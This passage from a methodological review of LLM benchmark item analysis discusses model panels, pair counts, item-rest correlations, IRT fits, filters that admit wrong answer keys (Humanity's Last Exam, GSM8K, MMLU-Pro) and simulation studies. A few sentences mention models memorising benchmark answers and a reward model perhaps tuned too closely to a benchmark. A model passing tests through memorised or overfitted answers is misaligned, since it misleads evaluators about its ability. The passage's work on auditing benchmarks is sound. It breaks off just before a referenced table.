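The scores in *EduArt* also show how the same items would have performed with a panel of only strong models. The five best models on single-answer multiple choice made 13, 16, 18, 20 and 21 errors, or 88 in total. Even if every error fell on a different item, all five models answered at least 370 − 88 = 282 items correctly. With only these five models, at least 76% of the items would have been constant, compared with 10% for the full panel. At least 245 items vary only because weaker models took the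 test.

The scoring rule also affects the count. The Indian benchmark's figures come from a strict rule that compares each answer with a reference text, under which the twelve models made 968 errors. Under a more lenient rule in the same paper, which also accepts an answer if a small language model judges it correct, only 151 errors remain. All twelve models must therefore have passed at least 406 − 151 = 255 of the same items, or 63%. But the judge makes mistakes. On 174 answers where it disagreed with a second judge model, a human reviewer agreed with the first judge only 43% of the time. The share of constant items under perfect scoring is therefore unknown, but it could be well above 36.5%.

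### Counting the pairs that an item separates

The pair count in *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* also shows how much each of the remaining items contributes. An item that k of the twelve models pass separates k(12 − k) of the 66 pairs of models. The maximum is 36, when six models pass and six fail.

| Models that pass (k) | Items | Pairs each item separates | Share of all separations |
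|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 12 | 148 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 or 11 | 72 | 11 | 13% |
| 2, 3 or 10 | 52 | 20 to 27 | 18% |
| 4 to 9 | 134 | 27 to 36 | 68.9% |

A third of the items thus account for more than two thirds of the separations. The average item separates 22.9% of the pairs, or about 15.

This count distinguishes between items that a cut-off on the pass rate would group together. An earlier draft of the paper treated every item with a pass rate of at least 0.90 as almost uninformative. That rule grouped items that all twelve models pass with items that eleven pass, although the latter still separate a sixth of the pairs. The pair count therefore shows how much evidence lies behind a ranking more accurately than the number of items does. For example, a gap of a few points between two models in the middle of the Indian ranking rests on far fewer than 406 informative questions.

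The pair count is a much weaker guide to whether an item is any good. Since the pass rate p is k/n, the count equals n²p(1 − p), so it adds no information to the pass rate. An item that only the six best models pass separates 36 pairs, and so does an item that only the six worst models pass. Likewise, an item with a single failure separates 11 pairs regardless of which model failed. A failure by the weakest model on the panel would be normal for an easy item, but a failure by the strongest would be a reason to check the answer key. Counting a separated pair as +1 when the higher-scoring model passes and −1 when the lower-scoring one does would distinguish these cases.

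On the Indian benchmark, some of the 134 items in the bottom row may separate models by how they write their answers, which has little to do with financial regulation. The paper reports that the answers rejected by the strict rule include some with "50%" where the reference has "fifty per cent". Gemini 2.5 Pro ranks tenth under the strict rule and first when the judge alone decides. The two rankings of the twelve models have a correlation of −0.27, which is too small to distinguish from zero with so few models.

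### How weak models raise an item's correlation

In *EduArt*, single-answer multiple choice has the highest mean discrimination of any format, 0.608. It is also the format that the leading models have nearly saturated, with six of the twelve models scoring above 90%. Both findings can hold because two models are much weaker than the rest. GPT-5.4 Nano scores 62.7% on these items and Pixtral Large scores 28.6%.

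An item can rate as good because a single weak model fails it. In a rough calculation that uses the models' average scores across the seven formats in place of their total scores, an item that only Pixtral Large fails has a correlation of about 0.65 with the total. If GPT-5.4 Nano fails it too, the correlation is about 0.80. *EduArt* classes anything from 0.30 up as good, so both items would pass easily, even though the other ten models would all answer them correctly. *EduArt* notes that its multiple-choice items separate weak models from capable ones but do little to separate the best.

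Those high values are still evidence that the items work, because an item that leaked its answer to every model would have let Pixtral Large pass too. But a correlation of 0.65 that depends on one model is weak evidence, since that model may have failed for an unrelated reason, such as trouble with the answer format.

Low values are more telling on a panel this wide. True/false items have the lowest mean discrimination of the seven formats, 0.245, and the next lowest, finding the wrong words in a text, has 0.445. True/false supplies only a tenth of the varying items but 24 of the 59 that fall below 0.10. The paper blames the scoring. Each item contains several statements and earns credit for every one that the model classifies correctly, so a model that guesses gets half the credit on average. The other 35 poor items are spread over five formats, including 17 in single-answer multiple choice.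 With such large differences in ability on the panel, each of these needs an explanation. (The correlations are with the total score, and the paper doesn't mention removing the item from it, but among 871 items that makes almost no difference.)

Chen and colleagues used a much narrower panel of models. Their item analysis covers five general-purpose models and one they had trained further on materials science, with overall scores between 45.0% and 55.4%. They left out the weakest model they tested, which scored 36.7%. Of the 177 problems on which the six models' scores vary, 73% correlate positively with the rest of the test, and the median correlation is 0.36. They take this to suggest that most informative problems discriminate in the right direction.

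That conclusion is reasonable for the benchmark as a whole, since problems unrelated to ability would have positive correlations only about half the time. But the correlations are weak evidence about individual problems. If all 177 problems had a true correlation of 0.3, about a quarter would still come out negative by chance with a panel of six, so the 27% that aren't positive could all be sound.

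Some of the positive discrimination may reflect caution in choosing options as well as knowledge of materials. On problems with several correct options, a model loses all credit if it selects a wrong option but only half if it leaves out a right one. Four of the five general-purpose models select every right option plus at least one wrong one on 35% to 49% of these problems. The fifth, GPT-6-Astra, does so on 19%, and the specially trained model does so on 5%. These two models also have the highest scores. Six models are too few to separate the effect of caution from that of knowledge.

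In *Lost in Benchmarks?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks, using eight models that were strong at the time, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5. They also included four clearly weaker models, such as Gemma-2B and Vicuna-7B, because they worried that strong models alone would solve most items and so hide how well the items discriminate.

Including four weak models improves the panel, but twelve answers per item are still too few to reveal much about each one. Twelve models can produce only 2¹² = 4,096 different patterns of right and wrong answers, so more than ten items on average must share each pattern. Zhou and colleagues nevertheless fit the four-parameter IRT curve to every item, and they set aside some of the answers for testing, which leaves even fewer for estimating each item. When they repeated the estimation on random subsets of the items,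 the estimates correlated at between 0.74 and 0.95 with those from the full set. The method therefore gives similar results when the other items change, but this check doesn't show what would happen with different models.

### Matching the panel's level to the test

A panel can have a wide spread and still be too weak or too strong for the items. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* groups the items of MMLU and MMLU-Pro by pass rate and gives the mean item-rest correlation in each band. The bands exclude the 22 constant items.

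| Pass rate | MMLU items | Mean correlation | MMLU-Pro items | Mean correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 144 | −0.02 | 86 | 0.06 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 172 | 0.14 | 86 | 0.29 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 175 | 0.42 | 152 | 0.47 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 74 | 0.46 | 281 | 0.59 |
| 0.8 and above | 2 | 0.38 | 373 | 0.50 |

MMLU was hard for the older models. More than half of its items (316 of 567) have pass rates below 0.4, a cutoff not far above the 0.25 expected from blind guessing with four options. In the lowest band, the mean correlation is about zero, as we would expect if even the better models on the panel were mostly guessing or choosing the same tempting wrong answer. Some of these items may have wrong keys, and others may be sound but too hard for models from before November 2023.

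MMLU-Pro provides some of the best evidence that easy items can work well. At least 80% of the newer models pass each of the 373 items in the bottom row, but the mean correlation is still 0.50, which is very good by the usual rules of thumb for classroom tests. The paper treats the large number of easy items as a sign that MMLU-Pro is becoming saturated. That is true if the purpose is to challenge the best models, but these items still separate the weaker models on the panel from the stronger ones.

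The paper also reports that MMLU-Pro has a smaller proportion of poorly discriminating items than MMLU, which fits its designers' aim of a cleaner test. The mean correlation, weighted by band size, is 0.23 for MMLU and 0.46 for MMLU-Pro. But if MMLU-Pro's items had fallen into the five bands in the same proportions as MMLU's, its mean would have been 0.33. More than half of the difference therefore comes from the distribution of pass rates, which depends on how strong the models were relative to the test.

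The remaining difference of 0.10 may come from better items, but it may also arise because the newer models differ more in ability or because MMLU-Pro has more wrong options per question, so guesses succeed less often. The difference within pass-rate bands is clearest between 0.6 and 0.8 and is not statistically significant between 0.4 and 0.6. MMLU has only two items in the top band, too few for a comparison.

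The discrimination estimates in *GIM* form a tent shape across item difficulty, which reflects the same dependence on level within a single benchmark. The median estimate is about 1, and a tenth of the items have values of 2.40 or more. The high values are concentrated at difficulties between −3 and +3, while items below −5 or above +5 have low values. *GIM* reports 47 configurations, each a model or a group of people with AI assistance, and they span only about 3 units of ability. The best AI model is at 1.63.

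The mechanical part of the drop at the extremes comes from the paper's formula. *GIM* gives partial credit, so each score p lies between 0 and 1. The analysis raises scores of 0 to 0.001, converts every score to ln(p / (1 − p)), which turns 0.001 into −6.9, and fits a straight line, a(θ − b), to the converted scores, where θ is ability and a is the slope. If every configuration scores zero on an item, the converted scores are −6.9 at every level of ability, and only a line with a shallow slope fits them closely. Such a line reaches the half-credit point, which defines the difficulty b, only at a very high ability. With a slope of 0.5, b is about 14, near the benchmark's maximum of 14.9. The item's low discrimination and extreme difficulty therefore both result from every configuration failing it.

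### Items that no model passes

*GIM* keeps its hardest items in reserve for stronger models. Chen and colleagues similarly describe 129 problems as headroom because none of their five general-purpose models solved them exactly.

Such a reserve is useful only if the items are sound, and the models' failures don't show that they are. On 81 of the 129 problems, at least three of the five models gave the same wrong answer. The models may share a misconception, which would make these problems especially valuable, or the key may be wrong and the models right. Chen and colleagues had two language models check every problem against its source, and experts in the field reviewed each one, so wrong keys should be less common than in a hastily built test. The 81 problems would still be the obvious place to start a second review.

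A problem can also be impossible to solve even if its answer key is correct. Many of the materials problems ask for a withheld experimental result, which the evidence in the question may not determine. In one, about a copper alloy reinforced with graphene, GPT-6-Astra calculated the same contribution to strength as the original study but did not infer the withheld overall strength, on the grounds that the evidence was insufficient. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this contribution alone does not establish the overall strength. If the evidence is insufficient, a better model will outperform a weaker one only by luck, so the item will not distinguish between them.

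Fitting an IRT curve doesn't resolve this, because the result depends on which curve the researchers choose. The formula in *GIM* has no upper limit below full marks, so every failure counts as evidence of difficulty, and many items get difficulty estimates far above the best model's ability. Zhou and colleagues use a formula with such a limit, d, which they call feasibility. They find almost no items with a difficulty above 1.0, while DeepSeek-V3 has an estimated ability above 3.0, and they conclude that even the hardest questions are well below the level of the best models.

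That conclusion goes too far, because a difficulty estimate below the best model's ability does not prove that the model passes the item. With a slope of 2 and a difficulty of 1, a model at ability 3 is 98% of the way from the curve's lower limit to its upper limit, d. If the model still often fails the item, the fit has to lower d. The benchmark with the best overall rank in their study, Chinese SimpleQA, is among the three hardest but only ninth of eleven for feasibility, which suggests that the fit accounted for many failures by lowering d. They also say that Chinese SimpleQA, TheoremQA and GPQA Diamond still challenge many models.

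The two papers use different benchmarks, so each paper's results could be right for its own items. But if no model has passed an item, its answers fit a very high b (better models will solve it) and a very low d (nobody will) equally well.

Data from human participants may settle some of these cases. For *GIM*, 246 people with access to AI models and search tools each attempted 20 items, with six attempts planned per item. The paper combines the usable attempts into overall scores. Results for each item would show whether anyone earned full marks on an item that every model failed, which would be good evidence that the item can be solved.

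### Era, family and benchmark change together

Most of these studies used existing panels of models, so several things differ between them at once. The MMLU panel had older models and the MMLU-Pro panel had newer ones, so the difference in discrimination could come from the items, the models, or both. Resampling the models in the MMLU-Pro panel changed its estimates little, but resampling on one test can't show how the other panel would have done on it. Giving both tests to both groups of models would separate the two explanations.

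Some of the items may also have been in newer models' training data. If every model on a panel has memorised an answer, the item becomes constant, just as it does when every model has mastered the subject. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* describes item-level data as a way to investigate such cases, and statistical signs of leakage as a reason to look further rather than as proof.

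A panel can provide less evidence than its number of models suggests. On the Indian benchmark, GPT-OSS 120B and GPT-OSS 20B score 77.1% and 76.8%. Both fail 43% of the items that at least one of them fails, which is the largest overlap of any pair; the median is 27%. If these two are the only models to fail an item, the pair count is 2 × 10 = 20 separations, compared with 11 if only one had failed, although the second failure adds little new information. In *GIM*, the 47 reported configurations come from only 22 models, because many models appear several times with different amounts of thinking. The 72 models on the MMLU-Pro panel belong to 20 families.

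Even a varied panel could miss some giveaways. The Indian benchmark includes 62 items that ask whether two passages contradict each other. The correct answer is "No" for 53 of them, so a program that always answers "No" would score 85.5%. Two of the twelve models scored lower than that. When all twelve pass one of the "No" items, they may have compared the passages correctly, or some may have answered "No" by default because they noticed nothing wrong. Their answers don't show which happened, because all the models were given the passages. Giving a model the question without the passages would show how often it passes by default.

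## Faulty items: what strong-model filters let in and mixed panels find

Benchmark builders who want hard questions often write many candidates and keep the ones that strong models get wrong. This reliably produces a hard test, but a model is also marked wrong when the answer key is wrong or the wording allows two answers, so faulty questions get through the filter more easily than sound ones. A panel of models with a wide range of ability can find many of these faults afterwards, because a wrong key tends to make stronger models score worse than weaker ones on that question.

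### Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced the best-known benchmark of this kind, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. The Nature version, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), describes the filter. Contributors first gave each question to several frontier models. A short-answer question passed only if the models could not solve it, and a multiple-choice question only if they did worse on average than random guessing. Out of more than 70,000 attempts, about 13,000 questions passed. Reviewers with graduate degrees then narrowed these in two rounds to 6,000 candidates and finally to the public set.

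If 5% of the attempts had a wrong key and the models missed that key in 95% of those cases, 4.75 of every 100 attempts would have passed the filter with a wrong key. About 18.6 of every 100 attempts passed in total, so the filter would have raised the share of wrong keys from 5% to about 26% before any reviewer saw the questions.

The effect grows as the filter models improve, because they solve more of the sound questions while the faulty ones keep getting through. Revision can also increase it, because a contributor whose question the models solve can change it and try again, and making the wording ambiguous works as well as making the problem deeper.

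Later reviews suggest that the reviewers also missed many wrong answer keys. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), a study of how models reason about physics, includes a close reading of 99 of the benchmark's text-only physics questions. The official answer was incorrect or physically impossible in 16 of them, or 16% (95% confidence interval about 10% to 25%). The study also dropped 11 of the 90 questions meant for its main analysis, some because the problem was ill-posed or contradicted itself.

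The estimated error rate is higher for chemistry and biology. FutureHouse, a research laboratory, reported in July 2025 that about 30% of the answers in those subjects were likely wrong, and the revised preprint by Phan and colleagues cites its review. Neither review covered mathematics, which makes up 41% of the questions, so the error rate for the whole benchmark is uncertain.

The benchmark's makers invited corrections from the public after its release. According to Scale AI, they also removed questions whose answers were easy to look up and replaced some of them from a backup pool. Removing those questions addressed a separate problem from wrong answer keys, since a question can have a wrong key even if its answer is impossible to look up.

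Scores have risen quickly from early results of 2.7% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 8.0% for its o1 model, which were low partly because the filter had removed questions that such models could answer. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, lists 55.5% for Claude Fable 5 on the 2,158 text-only questions. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools.

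Wrong keys limit how high such scores can go. If one key in five were wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score about 80%, and a score of 74.2% would mean a model had solved about 93% of the questions with correct keys. A score well above the limit would suggest the model had memorised wrong answers.

HLE's makers, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, have since released HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions. Half test reasoning and half test knowledge, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The same firm's *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5* (2026) reports a score of 68% for Claude Opus 5.5 on this set. That score isn't directly comparable with those on the full set, because both the model and the questions differ.

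Item statistics also provide some minor evidence. Sharma, Nadela and Matteson gave HLE's 513 text-only multiple-choice questions to 37 models in *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, a Stanford student project, and kept the 29 models with nearly complete answers. All 29 failed the same 85 questions. The students attributed this to extreme difficulty, but difficulty alone is not enough to explain it, because guessing usually produces some correct answers. If 29 models guessed independently on five-option questions, they would all miss about one question in 650 (0.8²⁹ ≈ 0.0015). With ten options, they would all miss about one in 21. On many of the 85 questions, the models therefore probably favored the same wrong options, or a right option that the key marks as wrong.

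The students fitted IRT curves to the other 428 questions and found a median discrimination of 1.49, so most of these questions separate models. The test is most informative at an ability of −0.35 and much less so above 0, where the strongest models are. However, 29 models are very few for estimating two parameters per item, and the curves don't account for guessing. The discrimination estimates range from 0 to an imposed cap of 5. If the fit ruled out negative values, it would have hidden negative discrimination, which is the clearest sign of a wrong answer key.

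### Humanity's First Exam

Keeping only the questions that models get wrong causes the same problem with easy questions. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote questions that people find simple, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They had five models answer each question four times and kept the question if any of the twenty answers was wrong.

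This filter is far more lenient than the one for Humanity's Last Exam, but it still selects faulty questions at a higher rate than sound ones. If models answer a sound question correctly 99.5% of the time, the chance of at least one error in twenty tries is under 10% (1 − 0.995²⁰ ≈ 0.095). A question with a wrong answer key will almost always produce at least one. If 5% of the drafts had wrong keys, about 36% of the selected questions would have them.

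Kelly and colleagues threw out more than half of their questions after checking them. They had expanded each question into a family of five similar ones, which gave 315 families. Four people tried the original question from each family with pen and paper, and the team dropped the 64 families where fewer than three of the four matched the key. An audit of the remaining 251 removed another 115, or 46%. The reasons included ambiguous wording or pictures, wrong keys, grading problems and variants that changed the task. Wrong keys therefore account for only part of the 46%, and some of the faults were in variants that the four people hadn't tried. The final benchmark has 136 families of four questions, or 544 in all.

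The five best of the 18 models tested get 96% to 98% of these questions right on a single try, so the benchmark looks saturated. Scoring models on consistency separates them much better. Kelly and colleagues calculated the chance that a model answers all four questions in a family correctly four times each. That chance is 80.5% to 92.4% for the five best models and 18.6% for the least consistent model.

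The errors are also concentrated in certain questions. If they were spread evenly, a model that is right 97% of the time would get all sixteen answers right in only 61% of families (0.97¹⁶), but the five best models average 85.8%. The questions these models keep missing could be faulty ones that the audit overlooked. To check, Kelly and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.2 review the answers marked wrong, and it judged only 3% of them possibly correct.

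### How a wrong key shows in the answers

Having people check every item is expensive, so some researchers use the response matrix to decide which items to read first. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) starts from an assumption behind most leaderboards, that all the items measure one ability and that more of it raises the chance of passing each item. Ranking models by total score makes sense if this assumption holds.

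Under that assumption, no two items should be negatively correlated. Let pⱼ(θ) and pₖ(θ) be the chances that a model of ability θ passes items j and k. If a model's results on the two items are otherwise independent, their covariance across the panel comes entirely from ability:

Cov(Xⱼ, Xₖ) = Cov(pⱼ(θ), pₖ(θ)).

If the chance of answering each item correctly rises with ability (θ), the covariance between two items can't be negative. An item that correlates negatively with many others must violate this assumption somewhere.

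For example, take a panel that is half weak models and half strong ones. The weak models pass item j 20% of the time and the strong ones 80%. Item k has a wrong key, which the weak models hit 25% of the time by guessing and the strong ones only 5% of the time, because they know the true answer. The covariance is

(0.2 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.05) / 2 − 0.5 × 0.15 = −0.03.

If only the strong half takes the test, and all its members are equally able, neither chance varies, so the covariance is zero and the wrong key can't be detected from it.

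A negative correlation is only a reason to read the item, because Truong and colleagues show that a sound item can also have one if it requires a different skill from the rest of the test.

The researchers tried the method on nine benchmarks, using answers from 40 to 91 models for each. They ranked the items by their average correlation with the other items and gave the 50 most suspicious from each benchmark to reviewers, including two medical professionals and a native Thai speaker. On the benchmark where the method worked best, 42 of the 50 items (84%) were faulty.

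That figure is less impressive if faults are common. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was one of the nine benchmarks, and a human check of its first 100 questions found about 30 invalid. The automatic grading was at fault in about 28 of these. For one item, the grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". A reviewer who reads only the question and the key would miss this kind of fault, but it shows up in the response matrix when capable models fail an easy item.

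Faults like these can distort the ranking on a saturated benchmark, because the leading models answer almost all the other items correctly. Truong and colleagues cite an earlier revision of GSM8K as an example. DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from the bottom before the revision and second from the top after it.

Models score higher on some items when they misunderstand the prompt. One item in AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark, tests whether a model will write a negative stereotype by using Australian slang to ask for a story about a scheming South Asian "bird", meaning a woman. Models that take the word literally write about birds and score better.

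Truong and colleagues also found that the method needs strong models. A larger share of the flagged items turned out to be faulty when they raised the limit on model size or allowed later release dates. Each change also added models, so the improvement isn't due to strength alone. They recommend using 60 to 80 models, including large ones, from at least ten developers.

### Comparing a rising curve with a falling one

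In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) used a larger panel of 114 models, ranging from one with 0.8 billion parameters to the leading commercial models. They left out models whose answers closely matched another model's. Their 20,986 items came from seven benchmarks, three with ordinary science and mathematics questions and four that ask which of several responses to a request is best.

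Even with this panel, 1,685 items (8%) were constant, and Land and Bikel dropped them before fitting any curves. (Here they ignored six reward models, which are trained to score other models' responses.) All the models failed 27 of the dropped items. Land and Bikel read these and found that 22 had a wrong key and the other 5 were matters of taste, so none was a sound but very hard item. All the models passed the other 1,658, and the method can't tell which of those are sound easy items and which are giveaways.

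For the rest, they first estimated each model's ability from the 16,300 items that correlated reasonably well with the others in their category. This kept most wrong keys from influencing which models counted as strong. They then fitted the four-parameter curve to each item twice. One version has an upper limit of d = 1, so success rises towards certainty as ability increases. The other has d = 0, so success falls towards zero. The indicator is the difference in fit,

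Δℓ = ℓ(d = 0) − ℓ(d = 1),

where ℓ is the average log-likelihood per model, which is higher when the curve fits better. A positive Δℓ means that the falling curve fits better, so more able models are less likely to choose the key.

A hypothetical two-option item shows why the panel needs both weak and strong models. Suppose the panel has equal numbers of weak, middling and strong models, which choose the answer marked correct 50%, 25% and 0% of the time, respectively. A curve that falls as model ability increases can match all three rates, but a curve that cannot fall fits best when it is flat at their average of 25%.

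| Groups in the panel | Δℓ |
|---|---|
| Weak, middling and strong | 0.14 |
| Weak and strong | 0.22 |
| Middling and strong | 0.10 |
| Weak and middling | 0.03 |
| Strong only | 0 |
| Weak only | 0 |

Strong models tested alone all fail the item, which could mean that its key is wrong or that it is just too hard. The answers of weak models alone seem to be guesses. Removing the strong models from the full panel weakens the evidence that the item is faulty more than removing the weak ones, because strong models consistently choose answers other than the key.

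Land and Bikel ranked the real items by Δℓ and compared this ranking with others of the same items. The table gives the share of items at the top of each list that have wrong keys. Average precision summarises the whole list and would be 1 if every item with a wrong key ranked above all the others.

| Items ranked by | Top 100 | Top 200 | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling against rising curve (Δℓ) | 98% | 95% | 0.84 |
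| Failures among the ten ablest models | 89% | 91.5% | 0.76 |
| Classifier trained on the curve parameters | 93% | 90% | 0.72 |
| Lowest item-rest correlation | 98% | 88% | 0.69 |
| Lowest upper limit, d | 95% | 87% | 0.70 |
| Failures, weighted by ability | 86% | 80.5% | 0.62 |
| Failures among all models | 80% | 73.5% | 0.53 |

The item-rest correlation, which needs no curve fitting, does as well as Δℓ in the top 100. In the top 200 it finds 176 wrong keys, while Δℓ finds 190. Counting failures among the ten strongest models finds 183, so most of the evidence about wrong keys comes from strong models. Counting failures among all the models finds only 147, because weak models also fail many sound items. A mixed panel therefore helps only if the method takes each model's ability into account.

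These percentages rely on reference labels from GPT-5.4, because Land and Bikel couldn't check about 20,000 items by hand. GPT-5.4 judged whether each key was right after seeing up to three models' arguments for the key and up to three for the strongest alternative. It is a strong model, so it may share the mistakes of the models whose disagreement the method detects. Removing it from the panel hardly changed the ranking, but this doesn't rule out errors that strong models have in common. Land and Bikel also read every item with Δℓ above 0.05, except those from the science benchmark GPQA Diamond. They found GPT-5.4 accurate on many faults, though it sometimes accepted a key when the choice was a matter of taste.

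Some of the faults are obvious. One item says that Marin and Nancy each eat 4 apples a day and asks how many they eat in 30 days. The keyed answer is 150, but the correct answer, 240, isn't among the options. Other errors spread from one benchmark to another. A question about how far a hawk's falling prey travels had the right answer in its original source, but its key became wrong when the makers of MMLU-Pro added more options. The error then carried over into another benchmark, JudgeBench.

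The method also misses many faults. It flags the 874 items for which Δℓ is positive, and 81% of these (about 710) have a wrong key or no single best answer according to the reference labels. Only 3% of the approximately 18,300 unflagged items have the same faults, but that is still roughly 550 items.

A model that has memorised an item's wrong key will pass the item, which can hide the fault. On the preference benchmarks, the reward model Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B agreed with 78% of the flagged keys, compared with 38% for its peers. It may have seen the items in training, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to the benchmark, but Land and Bikel couldn't determine which.

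### When strong models agree on a wrong answer

The main false alarms are hard questions with a tempting wrong option. GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level science questions that two independent experts both had to answer correctly, so Land and Bikel assumed that its answer keys were right. Δℓ was still positive for 6 of the 165 questions, and one of those 6 was in the top 200. They explain that on such questions weak models answer almost at random and are right about a quarter of the time, while stronger models choose the same plausible wrong answer. For example, on a question about the ratio of silicon atoms in the outer layers of two stars, the key is about 12.6, but the models' leading alternative is about 3.9.

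Stronger models do worse in both cases, so the models' answers don't show whether an item has a tempting wrong option or a wrong key. Land and Bikel didn't have the expertise to check the six keys, so some may be wrong.

Testing still stronger models can help settle the question. Suppose weak models pass an item 25% of the time and strong ones 5% of the time. Δℓ is then +0.04, which suggests a wrong key. If an equally large group of even stronger models passes the item 90% of the time, Δℓ drops to −0.28 and no longer suggests a wrong key. If the key were wrong, the new models would fail too, unless they had memorised that key.

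A panel that lacks the best available models will therefore raise more false alarms on hard items. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* shows two MMLU items on which some models that did well on the rest of the test did worse. That panel had only older models, so these could be false alarms. The number of models also matters. When Land and Bikel cut their panel to seven models, only 71% of the top 100 items had wrong keys.

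### Items that separate models for the wrong reason

An item can have a correct answer key and a high discrimination value and still not measure what its authors intended. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* gives an example from Task 15 of bAbI, an older set of artificial reasoning problems. The premises of one item include that wolves are afraid of mice and that Emily is a wolf, and the question is what Emily is afraid of. The task is meant to test simple deduction.

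The paper used factor analysis, which finds groups of items that the same models tend to pass. The items formed three clusters that closely matched their answers. One cluster contained all 240 items with the answer "sheep", and another contained 326 of the 332 "wolf" items. The third contained all the "mouse" items and nearly all the "cat" items. Models seem to give some animals as answers more often than others, and a model that tends to answer "wolf" will pass many of the wolf items without any deduction.

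The usual item statistics can be badly misleading. Suppose a panel has four equal groups of models, and each group always names one particular animal. "Wolf" is the answer to about a third of the items, more than any other animal, so the models that always say "wolf" get the highest totals. Each wolf item then has an item-rest correlation of about 0.99, which looks excellent even though none of the models has deduced anything. The other items have negative correlations and look faulty. The correlation measures only how well an item agrees with the rest of the test, so a mixed panel can't detect a bias that runs through the whole test.

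Truong and colleagues noticed a similar problem in MMLU. Many models prefer the option "All of the above". That option is usually correct when it appears in the subjects the team reviewed, except econometrics, so the models do surprisingly well on some of the harder questions.

RM-Bench, one of the preference benchmarks that Land and Bikel studied, shows the effect of a surface cue more directly. It presents the same pairs of responses in several styles, from a brief summary to long, formatted text. In the easy version the correct response has the fuller style, in the normal version both responses have the same style, and in the hard version the wrong response has the fuller style. The table gives the share of items that Land and Bikel dropped before fitting, nearly all because they were constant.

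| Type of request | Fuller style on correct response | Same style | Fuller style on wrong response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 22% | 12% | 3% |
| Safety | 34% | 23% | 14% |

The figures in the last column are also low because the short version of a correct response was often too short to be useful, so it was reasonable for strong models to choose the other response. One short version, for example, was a one-sentence summary in place of a recipe for escargot. Land and Bikel's method flags 32% of the chat items in this version as likely to have a wrong key.

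The first two columns give a fairer comparison. Matching the styles cut the share of constant chat items by nearly half and the share of constant safety items by a third. Many of the easy items were therefore constant because of their style, and even a panel with models as small as 0.8 billion parameters had none weak enough to fail them.

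## How many models, and how widely spread: simulation and resampling

A panel needs some models weak enough to fail easy items, and enough models overall that one odd result doesn't decide how an item is judged. Researchers have studied how many models a panel needs by simulating panels and by removing models from real panels while keeping the items the same.

### Simulated panels

In a simulation, researchers choose the true slope and difficulty of every item, generate answers from those values, and check how well the software recovers them. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, did this under 18,000 conditions. They took item parameters and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks, generated response matrices under three common IRT models, and fitted them with four estimation methods from recent benchmark studies.

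None of the four methods worked well in every case. Classical estimators, which testing agencies rely on, could become too slow for large benchmarks. Faster methods could handle large benchmarks, but could give unreliable item estimates and rankings when the panel was small or the models' abilities didn't follow a bell curve. Many AI panels have both problems, since they often consist of a few frontier models, a few small ones and not much in between. One of the four methods was the type of neural network that Zhou and colleagues fitted to only twelve models.

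*An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) reports that py-irt, a Python program that uses a fast approximation called variational inference, recovered the true values in simulations much less accurately than the alternatives. The researchers left it out of their work on real benchmarks. They were promoting their own method, but their result fits what Jiang and colleagues found.

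*Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* reports simulations with 100 items and between 25 and 1,000 respondents with normally distributed ability. From 100 respondents upwards, the error in slope and difficulty fell in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of respondents, so halving the error takes four times as many models. Adding items makes the ability estimates more precise, but it can't make up for having too few models, because the evidence about an item's curve comes from the responses to that item.

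The item-rest correlation follows roughly the same rule. With n independent models, its standard error is about (1 − r²)/√(n − 1). For an item with a true correlation of 0.3, the standard error is 0.27 with 12 models and 0.11 with 72, so a dozen models are too few to distinguish a decent item from one unrelated to ability.

Researchers can get more information from each model by recording the probability it assigns to the right option. In the same simulations, starting from 100 respondents scored only as right or wrong, adding 50 with recorded probabilities improved the item estimates slightly more than adding another 100 scored right or wrong. The size of this gain depends on the low noise the researchers assumed in the probabilities. These probabilities are unavailable for some commercial models, and a model that reasons before answering may have no single probability to record.

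### Two ways an estimate runs to infinity

The estimates can also fail in a small panel. Suppose six models have abilities of −1.5, −0.9, −0.3, 0.3, 0.9 and 1.5, and the three strongest pass an item while the three weakest fail it. With a difficulty of b = 0, the probability of exactly these results is 0.11 if the slope is a = 1, 0.65 if a = 5 and 0.995 if a = 20. A steeper curve always fits better, so the estimate of a grows without limit.

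Perfect splits like this are common in small panels, even for ordinary items. An item with a = 1.5 and b = 0 splits these six models perfectly about half the time. With twelve models spread over about the same range, it does so 13% of the time.

Small panels also make the other failure, the runaway difficulty estimate of a constant item, more likely, because they produce more constant items. If 5% of all models would fail an item, seven models picked at random will all pass it 70% of the time. This falls to 23% for 29 models and 0.3% for 114.

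Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Latency-Response Theory Model*, attribute their results from shrinking a real panel to these two failures. They tested more than 80 open models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on the mathematics benchmark MATH500. They used two prompts, so the 140 rows in their matrix probably come from fewer than 140 models. They picked the 100 most informative items, shuffled the rows, and fitted the curves to the first 50, 75, 100 and 125 rows. The table gives the distance between these estimates and those from all 140 rows. Xu and colleagues also tried a method that uses the length of each model's written reasoning, because stronger models tended to write more.

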